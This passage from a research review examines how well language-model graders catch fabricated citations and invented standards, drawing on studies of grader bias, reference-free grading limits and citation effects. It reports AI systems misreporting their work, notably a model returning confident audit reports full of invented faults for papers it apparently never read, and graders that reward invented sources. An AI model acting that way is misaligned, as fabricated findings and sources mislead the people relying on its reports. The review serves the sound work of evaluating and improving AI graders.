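Choosing between two answers is probably easier than grading one, because the differences show the grader where to look. But a forced choice prevents the grader from reporting that it can't verify either citation, and the general prompt gave it no reason to look closely at references. A prompt that asks the grader to check every citation might catch more fabrications but also raise more false alarms. The experiment can't measure this trade-off, because every pair contained a planted error and the graders always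 had to pick a winner.

### Graders that have the correct answer

Gharsallah and colleagues gave their graders a reference answer and studied a slightly different question, whether scores fall as the number of errors grows. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers mostly from Wikipedia. For each question, a language model wrote a faithful paraphrase of the correct answer and four versions with progressively more errors. In an answer about the US Declaration of Independence, the first of these four versions changes the date from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and by the last, the answer states that the country freed itself from Spanish rule.

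Six open-weight graders scored all 500 answers. The Pearson correlation between score and damage ranged from −0.62 (Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading) to −0.74 (Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4). It would be −1 if a grader's scores fell by the same amount at every level of damage.

The researchers also computed Kendall's tau, which only considers whether the answers are in the right order. If we write $C$ for the number of answer pairs that a grader puts in the right order and $D$ for the number in the wrong order, then ignoring ties

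$$|\tau| = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The graders' tau values were between 0.70 and 0.86, which means they put 85–93% of pairs in the right order. But a grader could get a respectable tau while often failing to notice the first wrong date, because five versions of an answer make ten pairs, and six of those are at least two damage levels apart. A planted citation, like that wrong date, is one wrong detail in an otherwise correct answer.

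Checking the answer claim by claim worked better. RAGAS, a widely used scoring tool, has a language model split the answer and the reference into separate claims, then computes a score from the claims that match. With GPT-4o-mini, its Pearson correlation was −0.87 and its tau −0.95. The researchers also built a version in which Llama 3.3 70B splits the text and a smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares the claims. This version reached −0.83 and −0.94, whereas the same Llama model used as an ordinary grader reached −0.74 and −0.86. The second model may account for some of the gain, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

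A claim-by-claim method would at least isolate "the source is NIST SP 800-63D-4" as a claim to check. Catching the fake would then depend on whether the reference names SP 800-63B-4.

The graders' results are hard to translate into a miss rate for two reasons. The planted errors were mostly altered dates, names and descriptions rather than invented documents. Some alterations also left the central fact intact, so keeping the score high in those cases may have been justified.

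### The Colombian grader's 91% agreement

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports the best published result for a grader checking citations: 91% agreement with lawyers and no false alarms (100% specificity). Its task differed in several ways from those in FBI, where all the results look far worse.

The grader, GPT-5.4, worked from answers written by experts. It broke each expert answer into separate ideas and marked which were essential. Then, for each model's answer, it recorded which ideas were present or contradicted, and classified every numbered norm. The expert answers often name the governing article, so in many cases the grader could compare the model's citation with the expert's. Its prompt also told it to examine each citation, unlike the prompt in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The errors were ones that 15 models had made on their own, so there was no list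 of planted errors against which to count the grader's misses.

The human check covered 323 of the grader's decisions, about 21 per model. A legal expert scored the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and two students looked up every cited norm. The 91% applies only to the answers among these 323 that cite a norm, and the paper doesn't report how many do. It doesn't report the grader's catch rate either, but another figure in the paper narrows the range of possible values.

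That figure is Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and it was 0.88. For a yes-or-no flag, it is

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_a - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $p_a$ is the raw agreement, here 0.91, and $\pi$ is the share of answers flagged, averaged over the grader and the lawyers. Solving for $\pi$ gives two possibilities, about 0.15 and about 0.85. With no false alarms, the grader must have flagged 9 percentage points fewer answers than the lawyers did.

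- If $\pi$ is 0.15, the lawyers flagged about 19% of the answers and the grader about 10%, so the grader caught roughly half of the faulty ones.
- If $\pi$ is 0.85, the lawyers flagged about 90% and the grader about 81%, so it caught about nine in ten.

The published figures are rounded, so the estimates are imprecise, especially the first, which could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The grader put 47% of all citations in the faulty group, which doesn't clearly favour either case. The 91% is therefore compatible with either an excellent or a mediocre catch rate.

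Neither estimate is very informative about invented norms. The grader found only about 80 in 5,250 answers, and at that rate the 323 checked answers would contain about five. The grader could have missed most of them with hardly any effect on the 91%.

The grader was generally harsher than the human team. It gave the answers an average of 2.32 out of 5 for legal adequacy, compared with the humans' 2.85, and rated only 8.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer, compared with 41.8% for the humans. So a grader can be too severe about an answer as a whole and still miss some of its bad citations.

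### When the grader has nothing to compare

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the grader didn't compare the content with anything. The paper examined ComtradeBench, a test in which an AI agent has to collect trade records from a simulated data service and submit a cleaned set. The benchmark's released grader gave the same score, 0.987, to the correct records and to a set with invented record numbers and a tidy description. It gave 0.648 to an empty file with a well-formed description and log.

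This grader is a fixed script, not a language model, so the result doesn't count toward the miss rates above. The script gives up to 30 points for "correctness" if the number of submitted lines matches the number the agent reported, but it never checks whether the records are real. When the researchers paired the correct records with a contradictory description, the score fell by 0.398, so an honest agent that made a clerical error would score lower than one that invented everything consistently.

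The same thing happened with real agents. In one set of runs where the agents had to do all the work themselves, the script gave Llama-3.3-70B's submissions an average score of 0.523, though they contained no correct records.

A rubric for a language model grader can have the same gap. If it awards a point for citing a specific standard and the grader can't look up the number, an invented standard can earn that point as easily as a real one. Unlike the script, a language model might still flag the invented standard based on its training.

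Other automatic scorers did detect the errors. τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while dealing with a user, compares the final state of a database with the correct one. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a correct entry with a wrong one in the same format, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.0. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard checks an agent's calls to software functions against a specification. Its scorer accepted the correct call in all 400 cases tested and rejected all 1,600 faulty versions, including the fabricated ones. Both scorers are simple programs, but each has a reference to compare the output with.

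### Graders that report invented faults

Graders can also make the opposite error and report faults that aren't in the text. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find planted faults in academic papers on supply chains and medicine. Each altered paper had a misspelt word, a reversed claim (such as "fragile" for "robust") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). The researchers scored 180 faults in 60 papers.

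| Set-up | Papers | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Two small batches, of 3 and 7 papers | 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Six batches of 8 papers | 48 | 4 of 144 |

In the last set-up, the model still returned complete reports, with page numbers and explanations, that looked exactly like the genuine ones. The model had invented many of the faults they listed, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appear in none of the papers.

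Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the amount of material, which is doubtful because a batch of eight papers is only one paper larger than the small batch of seven, in which the model found 15 of 21 faults. The model received links instead of the text and had to fetch the papers itself. It may have failed to open many of them and written the reports anyway, or the work may have accumulated over a long session. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a failure to retrieve the papers from an overload.

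The 3% catch rate probably doesn't apply to a grader that reads one short answer placed directly in its prompt. It is more relevant to a grader that must open a linked standard to check a clause, because if the download fails, the grader could still report a confident finding about a document it never read. An easy safeguard for planted citations is to have a program confirm that the citation the grader flagged appears in the answer before counting a catch.

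Even in the two smaller set-ups, the model missed many faults. It found 9 of the 12 absurd phrases, but only 6 of the 12 misspellings and 6 of the 12 reversed claims. Parekh and colleagues conclude that models miss plausible errors most often. They are probably right, but a difference of three items out of twelve could easily be chance. "Dolphin choir" also accounts for most of the absurd phrases, so those items weren't independent.

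Two larger studies that they cite also found that models miss many errors. Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, had experts insert contradictions into long technical documents, and the strongest model found 64% of them. Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used 83 published papers with errors that led to a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of those errors, and at most 6.1% of what any model reported was right.

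Low precision of this kind can be misleading, however, because the unplanted problems a model reports may be real. In the study by Lovering and colleagues, reviewers found that most of them were genuine errors in the original papers. In one paper used by Parekh and colleagues, the model reported six faults, none of them planted, and nobody checked whether they were genuine.

### What this implies for invented standards

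No published test plants invented standards, codes or circulars as a separate class, so any miss rate for them is a guess from related results. The comparison by Li and colleagues is the best starting point because it plants fabrications specifically and gives the graders no sources. Its four stronger graders, the two Claude and two Gemini models, chose wrongly 3–9% of the time on fabrications that GPT-4o wrote and perhaps 25–40% of the time on those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

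Invented standards are probably near the difficult end of that range, or beyond it. A number like SP 800-63D-4 differs from a real one by a single letter, and nothing else in the answer is wrong. A grader that scores one answer at a time has no second version to compare it with. I doubt that an ordinary reference-free grader with a general accuracy rubric would catch most such citations, but no experiment rules it out, and telling the grader to check every citation could change the result considerably.

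The age of the graders is another reason for caution. Apart from GPT-5.4 in the Colombian study and Gemini 3.0 Pro in the study of altered papers, the graders are models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. Zhang and colleagues included the newer Claude-Fable-5, but only as an agent whose work the script graded. Newer graders may well catch more, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better than GPT-4o-mini. But newer models also write the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fabrications were much harder to catch than GPT-4o's, even though the two sets had almost the same subtlety rating.

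A better estimate may not need a new experiment, because the release that Li and colleagues describe includes every test item and every grader's verdict. Someone could pick out the fabricated references among the 523 fabrications and count how often each grader chose the answer containing one. There might not be many, and most are probably not standards, but the count would at least separate how often graders miss invented sources from how often they miss invented facts.

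## Why can a grader without sources not tell an invented standard from an obscure one?

Suppose NIST had released a volume D with the rest of its digital-identity suite in July 2025. A language model could then have written the same sentence about SP 800-63D-4, and it would have been true. A grader that reads only that sentence gets the same input whether or not the volume exists, so it has to give the same mark, and that mark is wrong in one of the two cases.

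Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, put this limit in general terms. They write $w$ for the "world", meaning everything that an answer should respect, and $a(y, w)$ for whether the answer $y$ is acceptable in that world. If $h(w)$ stands for what the grader has to go on about the world, it is adequate only when

$$h(w) = h(w') \implies a(y, w) = a(y, w') \text{ for every } y$$

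A grader can judge every case correctly only if any two worlds that look the same to it deserve the same verdict. The worlds with and without a volume D look the same to it but deserve different verdicts. A cleverer grader would have the same problem, because no amount of processing can extract information about the world that the input never contained (a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality).

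A badly formed number would suggest that a standard is invented, but a well-made fake has a correctly formed one. The grader's only other resource is what it retained from training, which Kumar and colleagues call a "partial and unreliable" second channel. Without sources, its ability to detect invented standards therefore depends on how much information it retained about which documents exist.

### The same graders with and without the source

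Kumar and colleagues tested three graders (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) twice on the same material, changing only whether the prompt included the source. One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The graders' balanced accuracy rose from 0.565–0.587 without the document, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.775–0.795 with it.

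Gemini 2.5 Flash improved with the document because it raised fewer false alarms and caught more unsupported claims. It objected to 43% of the supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Combined with its balanced accuracy, these rates imply that it caught about 58% of the unsupported claims without the document and about 74% with it. False alarms matter because, as Kumar and colleagues also found, a system that revises its answers in response to them can end up worse than it started.

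A more expensive grader didn't close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the three graders' scores without the document differed by at most 0.022. A second test used RAGTruth, a set of answers with errors marked by human annotators. It scored graders by F1, which combines the share of errors a grader finds with the share of its objections that are right. Opus scored 0.217 without the source, while Gemini scored 0.336 with it.

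One RAGTruth answer shows why. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give a cost. A grader given only the answer found no error in three runs. When the same grader was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

Checking an answer for internal contradictions didn't help either. Adding this check to the grader without sources reduced the share of marked errors it found from 65% to 30%, because the wrong answers were mostly self-consistent. An answer that cites SP 800-63D-4 throughout would also be self-consistent.

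These tests only approximate the problem, because the planted or marked errors contradict a supplied text and none is an invented standard. The LLM-AggreFact labels also depend on one particular document, so a grader could know a subject thoroughly and still be unable to tell whether that document supports a claim. A grader might have learned whether a standard exists, since that is a public fact, so the scores without the document probably understate how well graders can judge well-known standards from memory. Kumar and colleagues describe the scores as a plateau across three graders, not a limit on every possible grader.

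There are also reasons to be cautious about the paper. All three authors work for a company, Hosho. They wrote down their predictions before the runs but stored them in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify that the predictions came first. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar set in advance, and most of their theory's numerical predictions failed. The predictions about graders with and without the source on these two datasets did hold, and those results use the datasets' own labels and scoring rules, so the measured gap is more trustworthy than the theory.

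### What a model remembers of a document's number

Language models are poor at recalling identifiers, even for real documents. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models, none with access to a database, about thousands of US federal court cases. In one task, the models had to give a case's citation from its name. Counting refusals as failures, GPT-4 was right for about 28% of Supreme Court cases, 2% of appeals court cases and less than 1% of district court cases.

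These figures suggest that GPT-4 retains the citations only faintly, though they don't show that it would fail to recognise them, since recognising a number is easier than recalling it. A famous case appears in many documents, usually by name, while the number of a minor one may appear in only a few. Dahl and colleagues found that the models' errors, except Llama 2's, fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases.

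Invented standards are also hard to detect because their identifiers can fit into a real series. SP 800-63D-4 may seem familiar to a model trained on text about 63A-4, 63B-4 and 63C-4, since it differs from the real identifiers by only one letter. Partial recall of the real series probably makes the fake look more plausible.

A grader's own beliefs about the subject can also cause errors. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Kumar and colleagues found that a grader without sources objected to 54% of correct answers when it was given the question, compared with 20% when it was given only the answer. They suspect that the question prompted the grader to form its own answer and treat that as correct. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

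### Why not recognising a document proves little

If a grader flagged every citation it didn't recognise, most of the flagged citations could be real. Suppose it checks 1,000 citations, of which 10% are invented, and it recognises 60% of the real ones and wrongly "recognises" 10% of the invented ones. It would flag 90 invented citations and 360 real ones.

| | Recognised | Not recognised | Total |
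|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Invented | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The grader catches nine in ten invented citations, but only 90 of the 450 citations it flags are invented, so four out of five flags are wrong. Its balanced accuracy of 0.75 looks respectable because that measure doesn't account for how rare invented citations are.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of citations that are invented, $r$ the share of real ones that the grader recognises, and $q$ the share of invented ones that it wrongly recognises. The chance that an unrecognised citation is invented is

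$$P(\text{invented} \mid \text{not recognised}) = \frac{\pi(1-q)}{\pi(1-q) + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

In the example, an invented citation is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely as a real one to go unrecognised. Failing to recognise a citation is therefore weak evidence that it is invented, raising the chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5. For most flagged citations to be invented, the grader would have to recognise over 90% of the real ones.

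The assumed 10% is higher than some measured rates. *Who Checks the Citations?* gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting prompts and found that 6.57% of GPT-5.1's case citations were invented or had a mismatched case name. At that rate, with the same grader, about 14% of the unrecognised citations would be fake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* classed 1.6% of the citations it examined as non-existent, which would lower the figure to 3.5%.

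The assumption that the grader wrongly recognises only 10% of the fakes is also generous if they look like SP 800-63D-4. If it wrongly recognised half of them, only 12% of the unrecognised citations in the original example would be invented, barely more than the 10% among all citations.

A developer who sees 360 false alarms for 90 catches will probably tell the grader to object only when it is sure, and the fakes then pass. The instruction makes the grader less ready to object but doesn't give it any more knowledge. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) found something similar in models that write citations, where an instruction to admit uncertainty reduced confident fabrication but didn't make the citations more accurate.

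### Asking models whether invented cases exist

Dahl and colleagues ran the most direct published test of this kind of memory. They invented court cases with plausible party names and a suitable law report, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262", and asked each model whether the case was real. They apparently used 1,000 invented cases for each level of court. In the main experiment, they had asked the same question about 5,000 real cases per level.

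Each cell below gives the percentage of invented cases the model affirmed, then the percentage of real cases it denied. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0 / 20.4 | 3.4 / 23.7 | 6.6 / 17.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.1 / 0.4 | 79.9 / 0.3 | 96.8 / 0.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 17.1 / 5.4 | 67.4 / 2.5 | 70.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 2 | 0.0 / 30.3 | 0.0 / 15.7 | 0.0 / 24.0 |

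GPT-3.5 answered yes to nearly everything, so its near-perfect record on real cases meant little. PaLM 2 did fairly well on Supreme Court cases and poorly on those from lower courts. The zeros are harder to interpret. Dahl and colleagues attribute the results of GPT-4 and Llama 2 to the opposite bias, a tendency to deny that any case exists.

A habit of saying no doesn't explain the table very well. A model with only that habit would deny real and invented cases equally often, but GPT-4 denied 93–100% of the invented cases and only 17–24% of the real ones, so it was responding to some difference between them. The habit explains Llama 2's results better. When the prompt included three worked examples, Llama 2 denied every real case at all three levels. Even without examples, it denied real Supreme Court cases about twice as often as real appeals court cases, although the models generally knew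 the Supreme Court's cases best.

GPT-4 may have been responding to the names. It affirmed over 80% of the real district court cases but could supply the correct citation for less than 1% of them, so it is very unlikely to have relied on a firm memory of the numbers. It might have remembered the parties, or "SolarFlare Technologies" might have sounded made up. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it could have done so by pairing real names with altered page numbers. That test would also have been closer to an invented standard. The password example has no name to react to, only a number with one wrong letter.

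Even if GPT-4's results carried over to standards, it would often be wrong when it said a document didn't exist. If 10% of citations were invented, only 31–37% of the documents it called non-existent would really be invented, depending on which level of court the results came from.

A grader also faces a harder task than these models did, because nobody asks it directly whether the document exists, and the answer it is grading takes that for granted. In another experiment, Dahl and colleagues put false assumptions into their questions about real cases. GPT-4 accepted an invented dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases, and an invented overruling 53% of the time. Llama 2 almost always rejected the false assumption, but often by claiming that a real case or judge didn't exist.

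Nobody appears to have repeated the fake-case test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is LegalCiteBench, which covers 21 models. In one task, the models had to find and correct wrong volume numbers, page numbers and law reports in a paragraph of legal analysis, without sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini scored 55.

Chen and colleagues take the results as a sign that models are better at checking citations than at producing them. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a very small model, scored 58 on the same task, ahead of both. It scored only 0.06 out of 100 at recalling the cases that a court had cited, so its 58 probably didn't come from knowledge of case law. The model could have reached that score by tending to give one verdict, and the published average doesn't separate catches from false alarms.

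*Who Checks the Citations?* tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on planted citation faults. GPT-5 found 84.4% of them with search tools, an improvement of 26.2% on its result without them. Its result without tools was therefore about 58% if the improvement is in percentage points, or about 67% if it is relative. These results cover five kinds of fault, including invented citations. The invented citations had deliberately implausible numbers, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", so they should have been easier to reject than ones that closely resemble a real document.

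### Do larger models know enough?

A reasonable objection is that GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones know far more. *NitiBench+* (2026), which supports this objection, asked 33 models about Thai law and checked whether each section they cited from memory existed. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none, while several small open models invented around 20% of theirs. The proprietary models' result is impressive because Thai statutes are not especially common in training data.

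However, it measures something easier than grading. A model that writes an answer can stick to the provisions it remembers well, but a grader has to judge whatever another model chose to cite. A model that avoids fakes in its own answers may still fail to recognise another model's. Models are also much less accurate from memory than when they are given the relevant facts. When Kumar and colleagues had two models answer general-knowledge questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 45% right from memory and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 32%. With the facts in the prompt, both got over 90%.

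The objection is strongest for famous standards. If a large model recognises 98% of the real documents in a well-known series, then in the earlier example 83% of the citations it doesn't recognise would be invented, so a flag would be worth acting on. A closed list also helps, because a model that has learned a law's last article number can reject any higher one. Most standards bodies and regulators keep adding to their series, so a grader can't reject a number just because it is higher than those it has learned.

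Even a larger model may recognise very few local circulars. Suppose 40% of the citations to some minor regulator are invented and the grader recognises 15% of the real ones. About 44% of the unrecognised citations would then be invented, so flagging them adds little to what the user already knew. Answers probably also contain more invented citations to local circulars, because the model that writes them learned from much the same text as the grader and tends to be unfamiliar with the same documents.

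Grading may also become harder as the models that write answers improve. According to *Who Checks the Citations?*, the cases cited by GPT-3.5 models typically had over 500 citations from other cases, but for one GPT-4o model the median was 105. Drawing on less familiar sources can make answers more useful, but a grader will fail to recognise more of the sources that are real.

A larger grader is no better at recognizing a document published after its training data ends. Dahl and colleagues found that models did worst on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and best on those from 1953 to 1969, which suggests that even documents from before the cut-off take time to become well known. A grader can therefore easily mistake a new edition or circular for an invention in its first months, when people are likely to ask about it.

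ISO and many other standards bodies sell the text of their standards but list the titles and numbers for free. Even a large model may therefore have been trained on a standard's title and number but not its text, and could easily accept an invented clause attributed to that standard.

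## Does a confident tone or an official-looking citation raise the score?

A grader that can't tell whether SP 800-63D-4 exists could ignore the citation and score only the 15-character rule, or it could give the answer extra credit for naming a source. It misses the fabrication either way, but the extra credit also rewards it. A developer who chose models by scores that included this credit would tend to pick ones that invent sources.

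To tell these graders apart, a researcher needs a third version of the answer, with no citation at all. Let $s_N$, $s_R$ and $s_I$ be the average scores with no citation, the real one and the invented one. Then

$$\text{credit} = s_I - s_N \qquad \text{penalty} = s_R - s_I$$

where the credit is what an invented citation earns over no citation, and the penalty is what it loses compared with a real one. If the three scores are 7.5, 8.5 and 8.4, the invented citation earns 0.9 points and loses only 0.1. A grader that ignored citations would give all three versions the same score, so its penalty would also be close to zero. A small penalty therefore shows that the grader missed the fake, but not whether it rewarded it.

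The experiments below test made-up books and studies, genuine references, and confident wording. None of them uses an invented standard, and none measures all three scores.

### Invented sources on wrong answers

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, ran an early test with 150 pairs of answers, using a language model to add an invented source to one answer in each pair. One example cites page 143 of a made-up book on comparing decimals to support the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. They then counted how often a grader's verdict stayed the same after the addition, and how often it stayed the same when they repeated the comparison unchanged.

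ChatGPT kept its verdict 66% of the time with the invented source and 91% of the time on a plain repeat, a gap of 24 points. The gap was 14 points for GPT-4o, 5 for Claude 3.5 and 1 for GPT-4-Turbo, and the last two gaps could easily be due to chance. Made-up books and quotations changed more verdicts than made-up web addresses did.

These figures don't show which way the verdicts moved. A grader that detected the fake citation and switched to the other answer counts as just as biased as one that switched to the answer with the fake. Ye and colleagues describe case studies in which a grader explicitly favoured answers because they had citations, so at least some verdicts moved towards the answer with the fake citation.

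Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, used newer graders and a measure that shows the direction of any effect. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and paired a correct answer to each with a wrong one. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the wrong answer with invented studies and academic jargon, without changing its claim. For example, one wrong answer cites "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%. The grader had to pick the correct answer from each pair.

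In a companion test, also built from TruthfulQA, the wrong answer was worded very confidently but had no citation, and the correct answer was supposed to sound unsure. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The last two columns show attempts to fix the citation problem, the first by warning the grader about it in advance and the second by having it criticise its own verdict and choose again.

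| Grader | Confident wording only | Invented citation | Citation, with warning | Citation, after self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

The first column suggests that the graders could identify most of the correct answers. Gemma, a small open model from Google, chose correctly 93% of the time against a confident wrong answer, but did no better than chance against a wrong answer with an invented source. A lack of subject knowledge can't easily explain a 42-point drop on the same kind of question, so the invented citation seems to have led Gemma to accept wrong answers it could otherwise reject.

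Yin and colleagues never ran the pairs in that comparison without added bias, so the graders' starting accuracy is unknown. The rewritten wrong answers were up to four sentences long, and the instructions also called for making the correct answers more casual, so length and tone may account for part of the drop. A citation also changes a claim about phones, such as that they die if overcharged, into a claim about what "Sokolov et al." documented, which a grader without sources can't check.

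At least one of the "fabricated" citations refers to a real paper. The question is what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* confirmed, and the wrong answer cites that 1998 paper, which was fraudulent and later retracted. The correct answer in the pair is that there is no link, "not totally sure though". Claude still chose the wrong answer after self-critique. In its critique, Claude called the research fraudulent but found no bias in the verdict because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly.

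According to Yin and colleagues, when self-critique failed, the grader had typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, yet kept its verdict. Of Claude's 106 original errors, self-critique fixed 28 and the advance warning fixed 62. The critique prompt may be partly responsible, because it instructed the grader to report bias only on clear, specific evidence and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased.

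The warning looks like the better remedy, but the test can't show that it made the graders more discerning. The cited answer was wrong in every pair, so a grader that always rejected citations would have scored 100%. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a new bias against cited answers, which would be harmful wherever the citations are real. A fairer test would include pairs where the cited answer is correct.

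### Genuine references that lowered the score

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found nearly the opposite. They tried to raise a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a grader compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In one version, they sorted the questions into 11 broad subjects and added real references on its subject to the end of each answer. In the other, they chose five to seven references to suit GPT-4's answer to the question and spread them through the text.

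Adding genuine references lowered the score by 49% when they were appended and by 48% when they were spread through the text. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, often gave "unnecessary" references as a reason for the lower score. In a separate test with the same grader but answers from a different model, changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by only 13%. Genuine references may therefore have lowered scores more than a factual error did. However, Feuer and colleagues report these losses as percentages of the original score, so a halved score could be a small change if the original score was low.

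Unlike in the other two studies, the references were real. This probably doesn't explain the result, because a grader without sources can't reliably tell a real reference from a plausible fake. The position of the references doesn't explain it either, since they had almost the same effect whether they were appended to the answer or spread through it. All three studies used paired comparisons rather than single scores, so the grading format doesn't explain the result.

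The grading instructions are a more likely cause. Yin and colleagues told their graders to consider only factual correctness, which makes a citation look like evidence. Under the Arena-Hard-Auto prompt, graders look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, and a list of loosely related references makes an answer longer without making it more helpful. The citations also had different roles, since "Sokolov et al. documented that phones die" presents the source as proof of the exact point in dispute, while a general reference on web development doesn't support any specific claim.

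If that is right, a citation to an invented standard is more like the citations that earned credit. In the password example, the document number supports the one rule the user asked about and adds only a few words. A grader marking for accuracy would have little reason to call it unnecessary. This is a guess, because none of the three studies had a grader score the same answer with and without an official document number.

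### When models answer instead of grade

The largest experiment on invented citations tested models as answerers rather than graders. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduced AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that each pair a claim with a citation. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and the prompts are split equally among the four combinations of true or false claim and real or fabricated citation. Seven models responded, three to the full set and four to a sample of about 15,000 prompts. A separate grader, Qwen3-8B, had the correct labels and marked whether each response was a hallucination.

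Fabricated citations had mixed effects on how often the models accepted false claims. They reduced errors on false claims by roughly 7 to 14 percentage points in three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini), increased them by up to about 5 points in three others, and had almost no effect on DeepSeek V3.2.

Citations had a more consistent effect on true claims. A fabricated citation made all seven models more likely to get a true claim wrong, and error rates rose by 3 points for DeepSeek to 22 for Llama. Real citations had a similar effect on six of the seven models.

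Both results for Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini would make sense if any citation made the models more inclined to reject the claim beside it. That would reduce errors on false claims and increase them on true ones. A grader that reacted the same way would give a correct answer a lower mark if it included a citation.

Some of the apparent errors may also have been reasonable responses. If a model objected that a made-up source didn't establish a true claim, Qwen3-8B might have marked the response as a denial of the claim. It gave only yes-or-no verdicts and couldn't check whether a source existed. Two human annotators reviewed 1,500 of the responses and largely agreed with its verdicts, but they worked from the same true-or-false labels.

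Mismatched citations probably added to the effect. By design, half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. On legal claims, DeepSeek's error rate was 7% when the citation was also legal and 36% when it came from another field. In general knowledge, error rates on true claims with fabricated citations reached 77% for some models. Even the "real" citations in that field came from the other three fields, so they didn't match their claims.

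Fabricated citations affected legal claims the least overall, and in many models the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Khurana and colleagues suggest that models treat formal legal language more carefully, and that low error rates without citations may also have played a part. This is mildly encouraging for regulations, which use similar language. But the fabricated citations gave an author, a publication and a year, as in a journal reference. None cited an invented statute, circular or standard, so the result does not cover official-looking document numbers.

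A made-up article in a leading journal had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal, with no consistent difference between them. The wording around the citation mattered more. Starting a sentence with "According to [source]" was one of the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models, while a bare author and year was the least harmful for six. An answer that begins "Under NIST SP 800-63D-4" uses the first format, but the benchmark doesn't show whether it would affect a grader the same way.

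### Confident and hedged wording

Confident wording has a smaller effect than the invented citations in the study by Yin and colleagues, and the effect depends heavily on whether the grader is given one answer or two. Datta and Baitalik tested this in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) with PolyJudge-Uncertain, a set of 5,120 short factual answers. They wrote a correct and a wrong answer to each of 320 questions, and worded each answer both confidently and with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably". Every version appeared in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and was given the correct answer for reference.

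When the grader scored answers one at a time, hedging made almost no difference. It accepted 99.8% of correct confident answers and 99.9% of correct hedged ones. An 80-item pilot had suggested a large penalty for hedging, with 95% of confident answers accepted and 60% of hedged ones, but the researchers traced at least part of that gap to awkward Hindi sentences that the grader could have misread. The gap disappeared after they rewrote the templates and expanded the set.

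When it compared two answers, wording nearly always broke a tie.

| Pair of answers (1,280 of each) | Confident answer preferred | Hedged answer preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, confident wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The grader could declare a tie, and did so for most pairs of wrong answers but almost never for pairs of correct ones. Confident wording hardly ever led it to accept a wrong answer. This broadly agrees with Yin and colleagues, whose graders resisted confident wrong answers 92–99% of the time without a reference.

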